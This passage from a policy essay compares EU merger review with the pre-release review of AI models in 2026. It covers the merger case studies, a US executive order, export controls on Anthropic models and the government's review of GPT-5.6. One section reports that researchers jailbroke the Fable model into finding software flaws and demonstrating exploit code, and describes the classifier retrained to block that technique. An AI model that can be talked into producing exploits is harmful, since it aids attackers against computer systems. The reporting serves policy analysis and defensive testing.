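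This is a way to classify settlements without seeing the harm directly. If a case was more likely than not to go to Phase II but settled in Phase I, the companies probably bluffed successfully. If it was unlikely to go to Phase II, they probably offered too much.

Garrod and Lyons applied the rule to 150 cases notified from 1999 to 2006, of which 92 settled in Phase I and 58 went to Phase II. They estimated each case's chance of going to Phase II from features such as its complexity, the Commission's workload and the proportion of markets that were plainly harmless. They classified 11 of the 92 early settlements, or 12%, as probably too weak. Half of the early settlements had less than a one-in-ten chance of going to Phase II, which in the model means the remedy was too strict.

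They also found signs that some cases were sent to Phase II unnecessarily. Of the cases sent there, 42% had looked more likely to settle. Of the eight that had looked least likely to go to Phase II, six were cleared without conditions.

Cases went to Phase II mostly because of uncertainty. The first case in an industry was 33 percentage points more likely to go to Phase II than the tenth, and cases about a possible future competitor were also much more likely to go. A higher workload raised the chance up to a point, then lowered it, perhaps because overstretched officials preferred to settle. Garrod and Lyons found no clear evidence that more harmful mergers were harder to settle. Among deals that raise concerns, then, the ones that go to Phase II seem to be those officials find hardest to understand, which are not necessarily the most harmful.

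The error estimates deserve less confidence than the findings about uncertainty. The model labels almost every settlement as too weak or too strict, because it counts a remedy as right only when the chance of Phase II is exactly one half. The paper acknowledges that many of the remedies labelled too strict may have been only slightly too strict. The abstract of the journal version, *Early settlement in European merger control* (Garrod and Lyons, 2016), presents the results on delay and uncertainty but no error estimates.

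The sample also leaves out the 2,062 deals that the Commission cleared in Phase I without conditions in those years. A harmful deal that officials failed to notice would be among them. The 12% therefore does not measure how often the whole screen fails and does not contradict the much higher rate of false clearances in the stock-market study.

The Commission's own review of remedies was less favourable. Garrod and Lyons cite its finding that only 57% of the remedies in 40 decisions from 1996 to 2000 were clearly effective. Companies had often offered to sell too few assets for the buyer to run a viable business. However, the review covered decisions from both phases, all from the early years of the system.

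### The dispute over leniency

The Commission has approved more than 99% of past mergers, as The Brussels Times noted. Critics who think the Commission is too lenient and those who think it is too strict can both cite that figure, for the same reason that a low Phase II share fits either screen in the example above.

Critics who consider the Commission too lenient focus mostly on digital markets. In *Google's hidden empire*, Blankertz, Rock and Shaxson (2025) counted more than 250 acquisitions by Google, of which the Commission had reviewed only four since 2004. It cleared three without conditions and one with remedies. It never reviewed Google's 2014 purchase of the AI company DeepMind. The number of reviews is low partly because the notification thresholds depend on turnover.

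Although the count is striking, an unreviewed deal is not necessarily harmful. Most of the 250 companies may have been too small or too far from Google's main business to matter. Calling any of the acquisitions a false clearance also requires guessing what the company would have become on its own. DeepMind, for example, might have become a strong independent rival or run short of money.

Blankertz and colleagues make a stronger case about deals the Commission did examine. They argue that its economic models make harm almost impossible to prove when a company buys a supplier or a business in a neighbouring market. Their main example is Google's purchase of the advertising company DoubleClick, which the Commission cleared in 2008 because it thought Google had neither the market power nor the incentive to shut out rivals.

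This criticism gained some support in February 2026, when Martinez Cillero, Napolitano and colleagues at the Commission's own research centre concluded that the usual measures of concentration may not fully capture the risks when large technology firms buy other companies. They suggested that authorities could treat the target's patented technology separately and let the rest of the acquisition proceed.

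On the other side, *A Dynamic Framework for the Assessment of Horizontal Mergers* (2026), commissioned by the mobile operators' trade association GSMA, argues that officials focus too much on prices and market shares, and that in industries with heavy investment they should also ask how a merger would help companies innovate and build new capabilities. A merger that raises prices a little could still benefit customers if it paid for a much better network. The research centre ICLE warned that the draft Guidelines listed so many relevant factors that companies could confidently predict the outcomes of fewer deals. Companies may then abandon good mergers as well as bad ones, and none of the studies above counts the good mergers lost this way.

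Barbini and Renié answer that companies have promised more investment and innovation for years, but that the September 2026 study found less innovation and higher markups. This is a fair reply to the general claim that mergers promote innovation. It is less convincing for telecoms, where much of the benefit would come from better networks, which patents hardly measure.

The short first phase may also disadvantage companies whose mergers have genuine benefits. When Airbus and Air France set up a joint venture to maintain aircraft parts, the European Commission reported that officials found some of the claimed savings plausible but could not verify them within Phase I. The Commission cleared the deal anyway. In Garrod and Lyons's data, all three mergers whose defence relied on efficiency gains went to Phase II. Three cases are weak evidence, but a company that needs such gains to win clearance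 may well have to accept a long investigation.

The Commission estimates that its decisions on mergers, cartels and other abuses together saved customers between €12 billion and €21 billion a year on average over the past decade. It calls its method relatively simple. The estimate has no separate figure for mergers and includes only direct savings to customers, so it cannot show whether a stricter or more lenient merger policy would be better.

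For the reform of the Guidelines, the Commission hired the consulting firm Oxera to study how mergers affect innovation and investment. Oxera reviewed more than 450 publications. Bank (2026), in *Conflict of Interest*, objected that Oxera also advises merging companies, including Mars in its purchase of Kellanova. Bank writes for the campaign group Rebalance Now, where Blankertz also works. The Commission replied that it had limited how much of the bidders' work and revenue could come from EU merger cases, and that Oxera had signed a declaration on conflicts of interest. With this objection, Bank gives a reason to read the study with care but does not identify a mistake in it.

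Much of the disagreement is about how large the terms in the escalation rule are. Critics who find the screen too lenient believe that the harm from a digital monopoly can last for decades, which makes *H* very large and justifies a full review even when the probability of harm is low. Those who find it too burdensome believe that *C* is larger than officials admit, because it includes good deals that companies delay, weaken or never propose. The studies of cleared mergers support the first group on the average effect of mergers, but nobody has measured the second group's costs well enough to compare the two.

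The two groups could also both be right about different parts of the system. Many of the deals that worry critics of leniency never reach the Commission, so a longer Phase I or a higher Phase II share would not affect them. National powers to call in deals below the thresholds might catch them. More member states are adopting such powers, and in 2026 the Commission and the national authorities issued a joint statement on how to use them predictably. Blankertz and colleagues expect little from wider thresholds unless officials also change how they analyse deals. The DoubleClick case supports this view, since the Commission cleared that purchase after a full Phase II investigation.

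## What individual cases show

The error studies average over hundreds or thousands of deals, so they leave out what officials knew when they had to decide. The public record is full enough to reconstruct this for a few well-known deals. The Commission cleared Facebook's purchase of WhatsApp and KKR's purchase of an Italian telephone network in Phase I, and later came to doubt what the buyers had told it. It took three other deals to Phase II. It cleared Mars's purchase of Kellanova, prohibited the Siemens-Alstom merger, and by late November 2026 seemed likely to prohibit a papermaking joint venture between UPM and Sappi.

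### Facebook and WhatsApp

Facebook announced on 19 February 2014 that it would buy the messaging service WhatsApp for $19 billion. WhatsApp's revenue the year before had been about $10 million, far too little to meet the EU's revenue thresholds. The deal reached the Commission only because Facebook asked it to take over a case that three member states could have reviewed. Germany and Austria have since added thresholds based on the price of a deal.

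Facebook filed on 29 August, and the Commission cleared the deal without conditions on 3 October. By then officials knew that WhatsApp and Facebook's own Messenger were among the most popular messaging apps in Europe. They also knew that many people used both, that rival apps were free and quick to install, and that WhatsApp carried no advertising. One remaining worry was that Facebook might strengthen its social network by linking WhatsApp to it. Facebook told the Commission, in the notification form and again in reply to a request for information, that it could not reliably match the two sets of user accounts automatically.

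In August 2016 WhatsApp announced new terms that would let it link users' phone numbers with their Facebook accounts. The Commission found that the matching had been technically possible in 2014 and that Facebook staff had known this. In May 2017 it fined Facebook €110 million but left the clearance in place. It said the 2014 decision had rested on several grounds, and that officials had also considered what would happen if Facebook did match the accounts.

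If so, the case is a weaker example of a failed screen than its fame suggests, because the Commission would have cleared the deal even if Facebook had answered correctly. But the Commission was judging its own work, and it had little desire to undo a merger that was more than two years old. Nobody knows what WhatsApp would have become on its own, so we can't tell whether the clearance was a mistake for other reasons.

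The case is better evidence about whether a review can check a company's claims. Only people inside Facebook knew what its engineers could do, so a questionnaire to customers and rivals would not have exposed the error. A Phase II demand for internal documents might have exposed it, if officials had thought to ask about account matching.

### KKR and Telecom Italia's network

In November 2023 Telecom Italia's board accepted an offer from the American investment firm KKR for the company's fixed-line network business, NetCo. NetCo included FiberCop, the two companies' joint venture, which owned the last stretch of the network, from street cabinets to homes. Other internet providers rent this infrastructure, so its owner could harm them by charging more or refusing access.

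KKR notified the deal on 19 April 2024 and the Commission cleared it without conditions on 30 May. According to The Brussels Times' *EU accuses US firm of misleading data in key telecom merger probe* (2026), the Commission had raised "serious doubts" during the review, after other operators warned that FiberCop could restrict access to its ducts and fibre. The Commission must no longer have had those doubts by the end of Phase I.

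The Commission relied heavily on KKR's account of FiberCop's contracts. KKR told officials that the long-term agreements with Fastweb, Iliad and other operators would remain in force and that FiberCop could not change their terms alone. The European Commission (2024) explained that these agreements prevented KKR from worsening the terms of access or ending it. It also found that the number of networks would stay the same and that NetCo would have little more market power than Telecom Italia or FiberCop already had.

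Operators later complained that FiberCop had raised prices under those agreements without their consent. The Commission opened an investigation on 24 July 2025. On 19 October 2026 it sent KKR a statement of objections, giving its preliminary view that KKR had, at least negligently, supplied incorrect or misleading information. KKR denies this. In Morningstar's *KKR Sent Formal Objection by EU Over Information Provided in NetCo Deal* (2026), a KKR spokesperson said that the firm stood by the accuracy of its submission and that the clearance remains valid.

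The Commission has not proved its case, and a price rise alone would not prove it. KKR may have described the contracts wrongly, it may have described them correctly and FiberCop may have broken them afterwards, or both sides may disagree in good faith about what a clause on prices means. Only the first would clearly be a false statement to the Commission.

Officials relied on a description of some contracts when they decided not to ask for a remedy. If KKR had formally offered to keep the access terms unchanged, the Commission could have made the clearance conditional on that commitment, and a breach would have been enough to act on. Now the Commission has to show that KKR misinformed it in 2024. Total Telecom's *KKR TIM deal gets EU go ahead* mentions reports that Telecom Italia had presented remedies a few weeks before the clearance. These were probably informal proposals, because a formal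 offer would have extended Phase I to 35 working days, and the Commission cleared the deal without conditions on day 25.

Officials were also better placed to check the claim than they had been with Facebook, because Fastweb and Iliad had signed the agreements and could say how they read them. The difficulty was time, because lawyers can take weeks to interpret a long contract on network access. The Commission reviewed the whole deal in under six weeks, then spent almost 65 weeks investigating this one question before it reached a preliminary view. That is slow but not unusual. The Commission fined the building materials firm Kingspan €40 million in October 2026 over statements made in a 2021 review, according to The Brussels Times' *EU slaps €40m penalty for false claims in construction sector merger* (2026).

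A Phase I review therefore depends heavily on what the companies say, but some of their statements are much riskier to rely on than others. Officials can test a claim about market shares against rivals' figures. A claim about what the buyer is able to do, or will be bound to do after the merger, is harder to test. When clearance depends on such a claim, officials should either get a binding commitment or take longer to review it.

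### Mars and Kellanova

Mars, which makes M&M's and Snickers, agreed in August 2024 to buy Kellanova, the maker of Pringles, for about $36 billion. The two companies sold mostly different products, so the usual concern about merging competitors hardly arose. Mars filed for EU approval on 16 May 2025. The Commission opened Phase II on 25 June because of a less familiar concern, that a wider range of popular brands would give Mars more power over supermarkets.

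Suppose a supermarket and Mars cannot agree on prices, and Mars stops deliveries. If only chocolate bars are missing, 2% of customers shop elsewhere, and if only crisps are missing, 1% do. If 3% leave when both are missing, the merger adds no bargaining power, because two separate suppliers could already threaten the same total loss. If 5% leave, because shoppers tolerate one missing favourite but not two, the merged company can threaten a larger loss and win higher prices. Consumers may then pay part of the increase.

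At the end of Phase I, officials knew that both companies had strong brands with loyal buyers and that the theory was possible, but not whether shoppers behave like those in the second version of the example. The Commission concluded that Kellanova's brands would not strengthen Mars's bargaining position enough to matter. It never sent a statement of objections, and it cleared the deal without conditions on 8 December 2025. The US Federal Trade Commission had let the deal through the same week the Commission opened Phase II.

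If the clearance was right, Phase II was a false alarm that delayed the deal by another 24 weeks. Opening it may still have been a sound decision, because officials have to act on the probability of harm as they see it on day 25, and even a small price rise in a market as large as groceries would cost consumers a lot. Officials also learned more about how to test the theory, which has some value for later deals between owners of big brands.

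The timing is easier to criticise. Nine months passed between the announcement and the filing. Officials could have used that time to request some of the evidence on how shoppers react to empty shelves, which exists wherever a supermarket has stopped stocking products because of a dispute with a supplier. It is not clear, though, that they had settled on the theory by then. Clearance then took until December, partly because the Commission had suspended the review deadline.

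On balance, this looks like a reasonable use of Phase II that took too long. About a fifth of Phase II outcomes up to May 2025 were clearances without conditions. If there were none, officials would probably be opening Phase II only after making up their minds.

### Siemens and Alstom

Siemens of Germany and Alstom of France announced in September 2017 that they would combine their train businesses. They filed on 8 June 2018. The Commission opened Phase II on 13 July and prohibited the merger on 6 February 2019.

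Almost any screen would have sent this deal to Phase II. At the end of Phase I, officials already knew that the companies were the two largest suppliers of railway signalling in Europe and close rivals in very high-speed trains. They also doubted that Chinese suppliers would enter the market soon. The main dispute was about what the investigation should conclude.

The Commission found that the merger of Siemens and Alstom would have raised prices for both signalling and high-speed trains. Railway operators would have lost a bidder in tenders that few firms could enter. Several national competition authorities shared this concern. The companies offered remedies in December 2018, but officials judged them inadequate. In signalling, the buyer would have received a mix of both companies' assets, some only on licence, and would have had to rely on the merged firm for years. In high-speed trains,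 the companies offered either a train that could not run at very high speed or a restrictive licence for Siemens's technology.

France and Germany had backed the merger as a European answer to CRRC, the Chinese state-owned train maker, which was larger than both companies together. The French finance minister, Bruno Le Maire, said that the prohibition would serve China's interests. Less than two weeks later, the two governments published a manifesto for a European industrial policy, in which they called for merger rules that took more account of global competition. They also suggested that the Council, where the national governments sit, might be able to override the Commission in some cases, but governments never adopted this proposal.

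The Commission and the governments disagreed about how far ahead to look. The Commission pointed out that no Chinese supplier had tried to win a European signalling tender, and that CRRC had not sold very high-speed trains outside China. The governments replied in effect that a company can be a serious threat before it wins its first contract. Later events support each side a little. CRRC's trains have run at up to 350 km/h in Indonesia since 2023, and in 2024 the company bid to supply ordinary electric trains to Bulgaria, then withdrew when the Commission opened an investigation into its subsidies. But Chinese loans paid for much of the Indonesian railway, so that project is weak evidence that CRRC could win an open tender for high-speed trains in Europe. Even if it could, passengers and taxpayers would have paid the higher prices caused by the merger in the meantime.

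Alstom bought the rail business of the Canadian company Bombardier instead. The Commission cleared that deal in July 2020 in an extended Phase I of 35 working days, after the companies offered to sell assets including Bombardier's share in a very high-speed train. Officials had studied the same industry a year and a half earlier, which must have helped. The contrast also suggests that the form of the remedies mattered more than the size of the companies.

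### UPM and Sappi

UPM of Finland and Sappi of South Africa plan to form a joint venture from their European businesses that make paper for magazines, books and advertising. They notified the European Commission of the plan on 19 March 2026, ten weeks before signing a definitive agreement.

The Commission already knew a good deal about the proposed joint venture between UPM and Sappi when it opened Phase II on 28 April. *Commission opens in-depth investigation into proposed joint venture between UPM and Sappi* describes the companies as the two largest manufacturers in Europe and each other's main rivals in two types of coated paper. The Commission doubted that other mills could or would offset a price rise. It was also concerned about the paper used for self-adhesive labels, which UPM's rivals in labels need to buy.

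The formal objections of 26 August were narrower. The European Commission's *Commission sends Statement of Objections over proposed joint venture between UPM and Sappi* sets out concerns about the two types of coated paper and no longer mentions labels. Four months of Phase II had strengthened the Commission's main concern and apparently removed a secondary one. Officials were also unconvinced that savings and environmental benefits would outweigh the harm.

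The companies argue that their market is shrinking. European demand for graphic paper has more than halved in two decades, according to a UPM statement in PaperAge's *European Commission Reiterates Serious Concerns about UPM and Sappi Graphic Paper JV* (2026), and UPM argues that a joint owner could close capacity in a more orderly way. That is plausible, since two rivals may each keep a half-empty mill running in the hope that the other closes first. But customers benefit from that competition while it lasts. A joint owner can close mills sooner and keep prices up, which is close to what the Commission fears.

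Herman (2026), in *EU Antitrust Regulators Set to Block UPM-Sappi Merger, Sources Say*, reported in September that the companies had declined to offer concessions and that buyers for any mills would be hard to find. UPM and Sappi then offered remedies on 5 November. PaperAge's *UPM and Sappi Submit Remedies in European Commission Review of Proposed Graphic Paper JV* (2026) lists them as "capacity optimization", safeguards for customers and investments in cleaner production. The companies did not offer to sell a business, and the venture would work out the specific measures only after it was formed, so officials can hardly test what they promised.

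By 27 November UPM understood that officials considered the remedies offered for its joint venture with Sappi unlikely to be sufficient. In PaperAge's *European Competition Authority Says Remedies Proposed by UPM-Sappi for Joint Venture Not Sufficient* (2026), UPM said that large customers had seen merit in the remedies and that it had complained to the Commission's hearing officer about a biased market test. This is only UPM's account of a confidential process. The commissioners had not yet decided, and UPM was considering an appeal if they prohibited the deal.

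The deadline has moved several times, and the reports of it conflict. The Commission's April announcement gave 26 October as the end of 90 working days. EUWID's *EU Temporarily Suspends Review of UPM-Sappi Joint Venture* (2026) and Boyce (2026), in *UPM-Sappi joint venture probe suspended by EU watchdog*, both give 8 September, which is what one gets by counting 90 working days from 28 April and leaving out the Commission's holidays. The Commission stopped the clock from 26 May because it lacked information and documents, and the deadline then became 11 November. In early October the Commission gained another month, according to Law360's *EU Extends Deadline To Review Papermakers' €1.4B JV Plan*. EconoTimes' *UPM Says DG COMP Sees Graphic-Paper Venture With Sappi Unlikely to Gain Approval* (2026) gives the current deadline as 8 January 2027 and credits Reuters for it. These dates fit together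 if the suspension lasted about nine weeks:

| What set the deadline | Working days added | Resulting deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Phase II | 90 | 8 September 2026 |
| Clock stopped from 26 May | about 45 | 11 November 2026 |
| Agreed extension | 20 | 9 December 2026 |
| Remedies offered on 5 November | 15 | 8 January 2027 |

On this reconstruction, the case has used all 125 days that the law allows, plus 45 that do not count toward that limit. EconoTimes reports that the companies expect the venture to save about €100 million a year. If they are right and the savings would have started at once, 36 weeks of Phase II would postpone roughly €70 million of them. For a deal that seemed to have an even chance of doing harm, the investigation would be worth that cost if it could prevent more than €140 million of harm.

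### Time allowed and time taken

All five Phase I reviews ended on working day 25, the last day of the standard limit. Officials usually decide simplified cases around day 16, so they seem to use all the available time when a deal worries them. The companies' total wait depended much more on the months before filing and on suspensions in Phase II.

| Case | Announcement to filing | Filing to final decision | Legal limit after filing, without suspensions |
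|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook/WhatsApp | 27 weeks | 5 weeks | 5 weeks |
| KKR/NetCo | 24 weeks | 6 weeks | 5 weeks |
| Mars/Kellanova | 39 weeks | 29 weeks | 23 weeks, or 27 with an agreed extension |
| Siemens/Alstom | 36 weeks | 35 weeks | 30 weeks with every extension |
| UPM/Sappi | Filed before the final agreement | 42 weeks, if decided on 8 January 2027 | 30 weeks with every extension |

Holidays account for KKR's sixth week but only a few of the extra weeks in the longer cases. The Siemens decision, for example, came about 137 working days after Phase II opened, 12 more than the law allows without a suspension.

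### Why famous cases say little about frequency

A single case can show that something happens. KKR and Facebook show that officials do not always verify the statements they rely on in Phase I, and Mars shows that they can open Phase II on a theory they later drop. But these five deals are a very poor sample for estimating how often either happens. Three of them went to Phase II, compared with about 3% of all notified deals. All were worth more than a billion euros, and each became known because something went wrong or somebody powerful objected.

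False statements come to light only when people outside the merging companies can notice the evidence. WhatsApp published its new terms. FiberCop's customers are telecoms companies that have lawyers and compare each bill with a contract. But if the Commission cleared a merger of two door-hinge makers based on a wrong market share, builders might pay slightly more for years without connecting it to the merger.

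Suppose 5% of the Commission's roughly 8,650 unconditional Phase I clearances, or about 430, relied on a false statement, and one in fifty of those cases came to light. About nine cases would be known. The number would be the same if only 0.2% of clearances, or about 17, relied on a false statement and half of those cases came to light. Newspapers would report the same number of cases in both scenarios, although the screen in the first would be 25 times as unreliable.

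The list of famous cases is biased in both directions, because it leaves out wrongly cleared deals that nobody noticed as well as thousands of harmless deals that officials correctly cleared in a few weeks. A random sample of cleared deals would avoid this bias, provided that officials checked the companies' claims even where nobody had complained.

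## How AI models are reviewed before release today

In pre-release review, a government or its appointed evaluators examine an AI model before the developer releases it. The practice is much newer than merger control and mostly voluntary. The United States and the United Kingdom test models by agreement with developers, while the EU requires developers to notify it of the largest ones. In June 2026, the US government intervened against specific models from two companies before it had settled its rules for doing so.

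### The American order of 2 June 2026

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with an unusual ability to find and exploit software flaws. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026), a critical account from a think tank, traces the government's later actions to this announcement. On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order nearly identical to a draft the White House had postponed a few days earlier, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026). An executive order directs federal agencies but is not a law passed by Congress.

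*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) directs agencies to build a classified benchmark of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models score high enough to count as "covered frontier models". The benchmark measures only cyber skills, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not be covered.

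The order also directed agencies to design a voluntary framework with the developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model is covered, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who get the model early. These partners are meant to include operators of critical infrastructure, who could use the model to find and repair weaknesses in their systems.

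The 30 days are counted back from the release to trusted partners, not from the public launch. A company that wants to give its partners a model on 1 September would give the government access on 2 August at the earliest. If the public launch followed three weeks after the partner release, it would come on 22 September, 51 days after the government first got access. The order doesn't limit how long the partners' stage can last.

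The May draft allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Thirty calendar days are about 21 working days, slightly fewer than the 25 the European Commission has for Phase I. The rejected 90 days would have been about 13 weeks, less than the standard 18 weeks for Phase II.

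The order does not require developers to delay a release, and it states that it does not authorise any mandatory licensing, preclearance or permit for new AI models. The law firm WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* interprets it as giving the government no veto and leaving developers in control of when they release. If the 30 days end before officials finish their tests, the developer can go ahead with the release. The order also creates no rights that a company could enforce in court, so a developer could not use it to challenge a slow review.

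Companies may still have reasons to take part, because those that stay out could be at a disadvantage when they seek government contracts or want to become trusted partners themselves (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*).

### A framework that the public cannot read

The agencies had 60 days to design the framework, and the administration finalised it in August. By 10 September it had still not published the text, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The text was still unpublished five weeks later. According to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), outsiders did not know which models the framework covers, who has seen it, or whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters to the United Kingdom, whose own institute tests American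 models.

Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that only large companies had read the rules, and that the preview had largely left out open-source developers, who publish their models for anyone to download. A coalition of groups from the left and the right wanted the administration to publish the framework. Senator Mark Warner and four other Democrats had asked about the government's standards in a letter on 4 August (Office of Sen. Mark R. Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026).

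There is a fair case for keeping the benchmark secret, because a developer that knew the questions could train a model to score just below the threshold, and attackers might learn something from them. But these reasons don't apply to the deadlines, the list of officials who decide, or the steps a company must follow. The Commission publishes all of these for mergers, along with the market shares that qualify a deal for the simplified procedure, while an American developer can find out whether its model is covered only by asking the government.

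### The withdrawal of Fable and Mythos

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used a different power, export controls, against two Anthropic models that were already in use, Mythos and Fable. The controls banned foreigners from using the models, which "essentially" forced Anthropic to take them off the market, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). A company that serves the public online can't easily tell which of its users are foreigners.

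The trigger was a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. Techopedia reports that researchers at Amazon used one to make Fable identify software flaws and, in one instance, demonstrate code that exploited a flaw. Anthropic disputed how serious this was. It said researchers could get the same behaviour from its own older model Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and that the work was routine defensive research. If other models could do the same, withdrawing Fable would have removed little of the danger, because attackers could have switched to one of them. This argument is weaker if Fable was better than the others at turning a flaw into a working attack.

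Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the controls began. Anthropic had retrained a classifier, a separate program that screens what goes into or comes out of the model. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing office, confirmed that the classifier blocked the technique in more than 99% of attempts. That is a large improvement, but if 1% of attempts succeeded, independently of one another, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once. A company can reduce this risk by banning accounts that keep triggering the classifier. The 99% figure covers only the technique that caused the withdrawal.

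Access to Mythos returned more gradually. Around the same time, the blogger thezvi reported in *The Once And Future Fable #5* that "more than 100 American institutions" had regained it, while the public still had neither Fable nor OpenAI's newest model.

The episode shows that the order's disclaimer protects developers less than it may seem to, because it covers only that section of the order and leaves the Commerce Department's existing export powers in place. The Center for American Progress accepted that the action against Mythos might have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. But it objected that the government acted in near-total secrecy while also fighting Anthropic in court over a separate attempt to label the company a supply chain risk.

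### How the government held back GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to release its GPT-5.6 models to everyone in late June. On 24 June its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government wanted a short list of trusted partners to have them first. In *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*, Stan (2026) traced the request to talks with two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology. According to Stan, the government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance.

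OpenAI's preview of GPT-5.6 began on 26 June with about 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Accounts of the government's role in choosing them differ. Altman told staff that officials would be "approving access customer by customer", which describes a power to refuse. OpenAI's public announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), says only that the company had shared the partners' participation with the government, which could mean no more than sending a list.

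During the preview, CAISI tested the models and OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also took part in the talks. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had approved the release, and OpenAI released the models to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval* (Stan, 2026) described GPT-5.6 as the first American frontier model the government had cleared for release through a federal review.

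| | The order of 2 June | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| What starts the review | The developer asks whether its model is covered | White House offices asked OpenAI to stagger the release |
| Who tests | The NSA director decides on coverage, using a classified benchmark | CAISI |
| Time | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model | 13 days between the partners' access and the public release |
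| Must the public release wait? | No | OpenAI waited at the government's request |
| Deadline for allowing a public release | None | None |

The review of GPT-5.6 therefore took place before the framework existed, in the stage for which the order sets no time limit. CAISI carried out the tests, although the order gives the main roles to intelligence and cyber-defence agencies. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* criticises that choice and argues that CAISI should lead the evaluations.

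Sources disagree on whether OpenAI needed permission. A White House official told Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide the timing. The Center for American Progress calls the arrangement a licensing system that is voluntary in name only. The official is right on paper, since no published rule required OpenAI to wait. But the company had just seen the government force a competitor's models off the market, and it had good reason to treat a request as an instruction. Techopedia also mentions a reported call in which Lutnick warned Altman not to release GPT-5.6 to the public without prior approval, and the official's statement is hard to believe if that report is accurate.

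It is also hard to tell whether the wait did any good. Altman said OpenAI made "many changes" during the talks but did not say what they were (Fortune, *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials*, 2026). They could have been important repairs to the safeguards or adjustments to the customer list. By contrast, when the Commission clears a merger with remedies, it publishes a decision that explains the problem and what the companies must do about it.

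OpenAI published its own account of the risk on the first day of the preview. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, the flagship model, Sol, found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not produce a complete working attack by itself. The company had used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100, a type of AI chip, to search automatically for jailbreaks that work across many requests. Outside testers also looked for weaknesses before and during the preview. A government office with two weeks could hardly repeat work on this scale, but it can check particular claims, as CAISI did with Anthropic's classifier, and test for dangers that the company has not considered or has reason to play down.

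The delay also had drawbacks. OpenAI argued that such a process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from users, including those who defend computer systems. The company has an obvious commercial interest in this argument, but its point about defenders is serious. A model that finds flaws helps whoever uses it first, so a short period of restricted access is useful mainly if the partners include the people who most need to repair their systems. The choice of partners can also favour some companies over their competitors. According to Constantin's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (2026), by 18 July the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

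### OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

Developers also hold models back themselves. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (28 September 2026) reported that OpenAI had chosen not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar".

This is evidence that a company will sometimes give up a launch for safety reasons even when it has a finished model and strong competitors. It is weaker evidence that company review is enough. OpenAI set the standard, tested the model against it and decided what to do with the result, and a company under more financial pressure might have set a different standard. Like a merger that the companies abandon during pre-notification, the case does not appear in any government's statistics.

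### How many models governments have tested

CAISI announced on 5 May 2026 that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to let it evaluate new models before release. CAISI had completed 40 evaluations by then, including work with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Senx AI's newsletter *Daily AI News* (2026).

Forty is the number of evaluations, and the number of models may be lower because an office can test the same model twice. The count also doesn't include the total number of releases or the outcome of each review, and the equivalent figures for mergers are what make the Commission's counts useful. Dividing the two interventions of June 2026 by 40 would not give a rate comparable to the Phase II share, because both came after the count and one concerned models already on the market.

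The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute also tests frontier models before release. Levi and colleagues describe this testing as voluntary for developers, but say the government's role is more institutionalised than in the American framework. In both countries, the time for testing depends on when the developer hands over the model and when it wants to launch. Without a legal minimum testing period, an evaluator has little protection against a developer that shares a model a few days before launch.

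### Notification in the EU and disclosure in California

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Under Article 52, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model passing that threshold, or of learning that it will. Because developers plan their computation in advance, the duty can arise before training ends.

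Notification does not start a waiting period, and the developer can release the model without the Commission's approval. In merger review, by contrast, the Commission can stop two companies from merging for seven months. An AI developer can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk despite its size. Otherwise it has to evaluate the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can carry out its own evaluation and can require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, but it would normally do so after release.

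Computation, like turnover in merger control, is easy to measure but only a rough guide to danger. A threshold could miss a small model trained specifically for hacking and catch a much larger, harmless one. The American benchmark measures a dangerous ability directly, but nobody can run it until the model exists.

Under California's Senate Bill 53, passed in 2025, frontier AI developers design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and government bodies have powers to verify what they say (Ziosi, 2026, *Trust but Verify*). The law has inspired similar ones in New York and Illinois. It is partly meant to collect evidence for later policy, since rules may be ineffective if adopted too early and may leave people exposed to serious risks if adopted too late.

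### Bills in Congress

Several American bills would give review a basis in law. Senator Warner's bill, which would have given the government 45 days of access, failed on the Senate floor on 29 September 2026. In early December members of Congress presented two new proposals, the MONITOR Act and a draft of the SAFE AI Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them with a revised version of the FRONTIER Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that a separate group of senators has been negotiating another bill since at least September.

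| Bill | Sponsors | Review and power over release | Status and timing |
|---|---|---|---|
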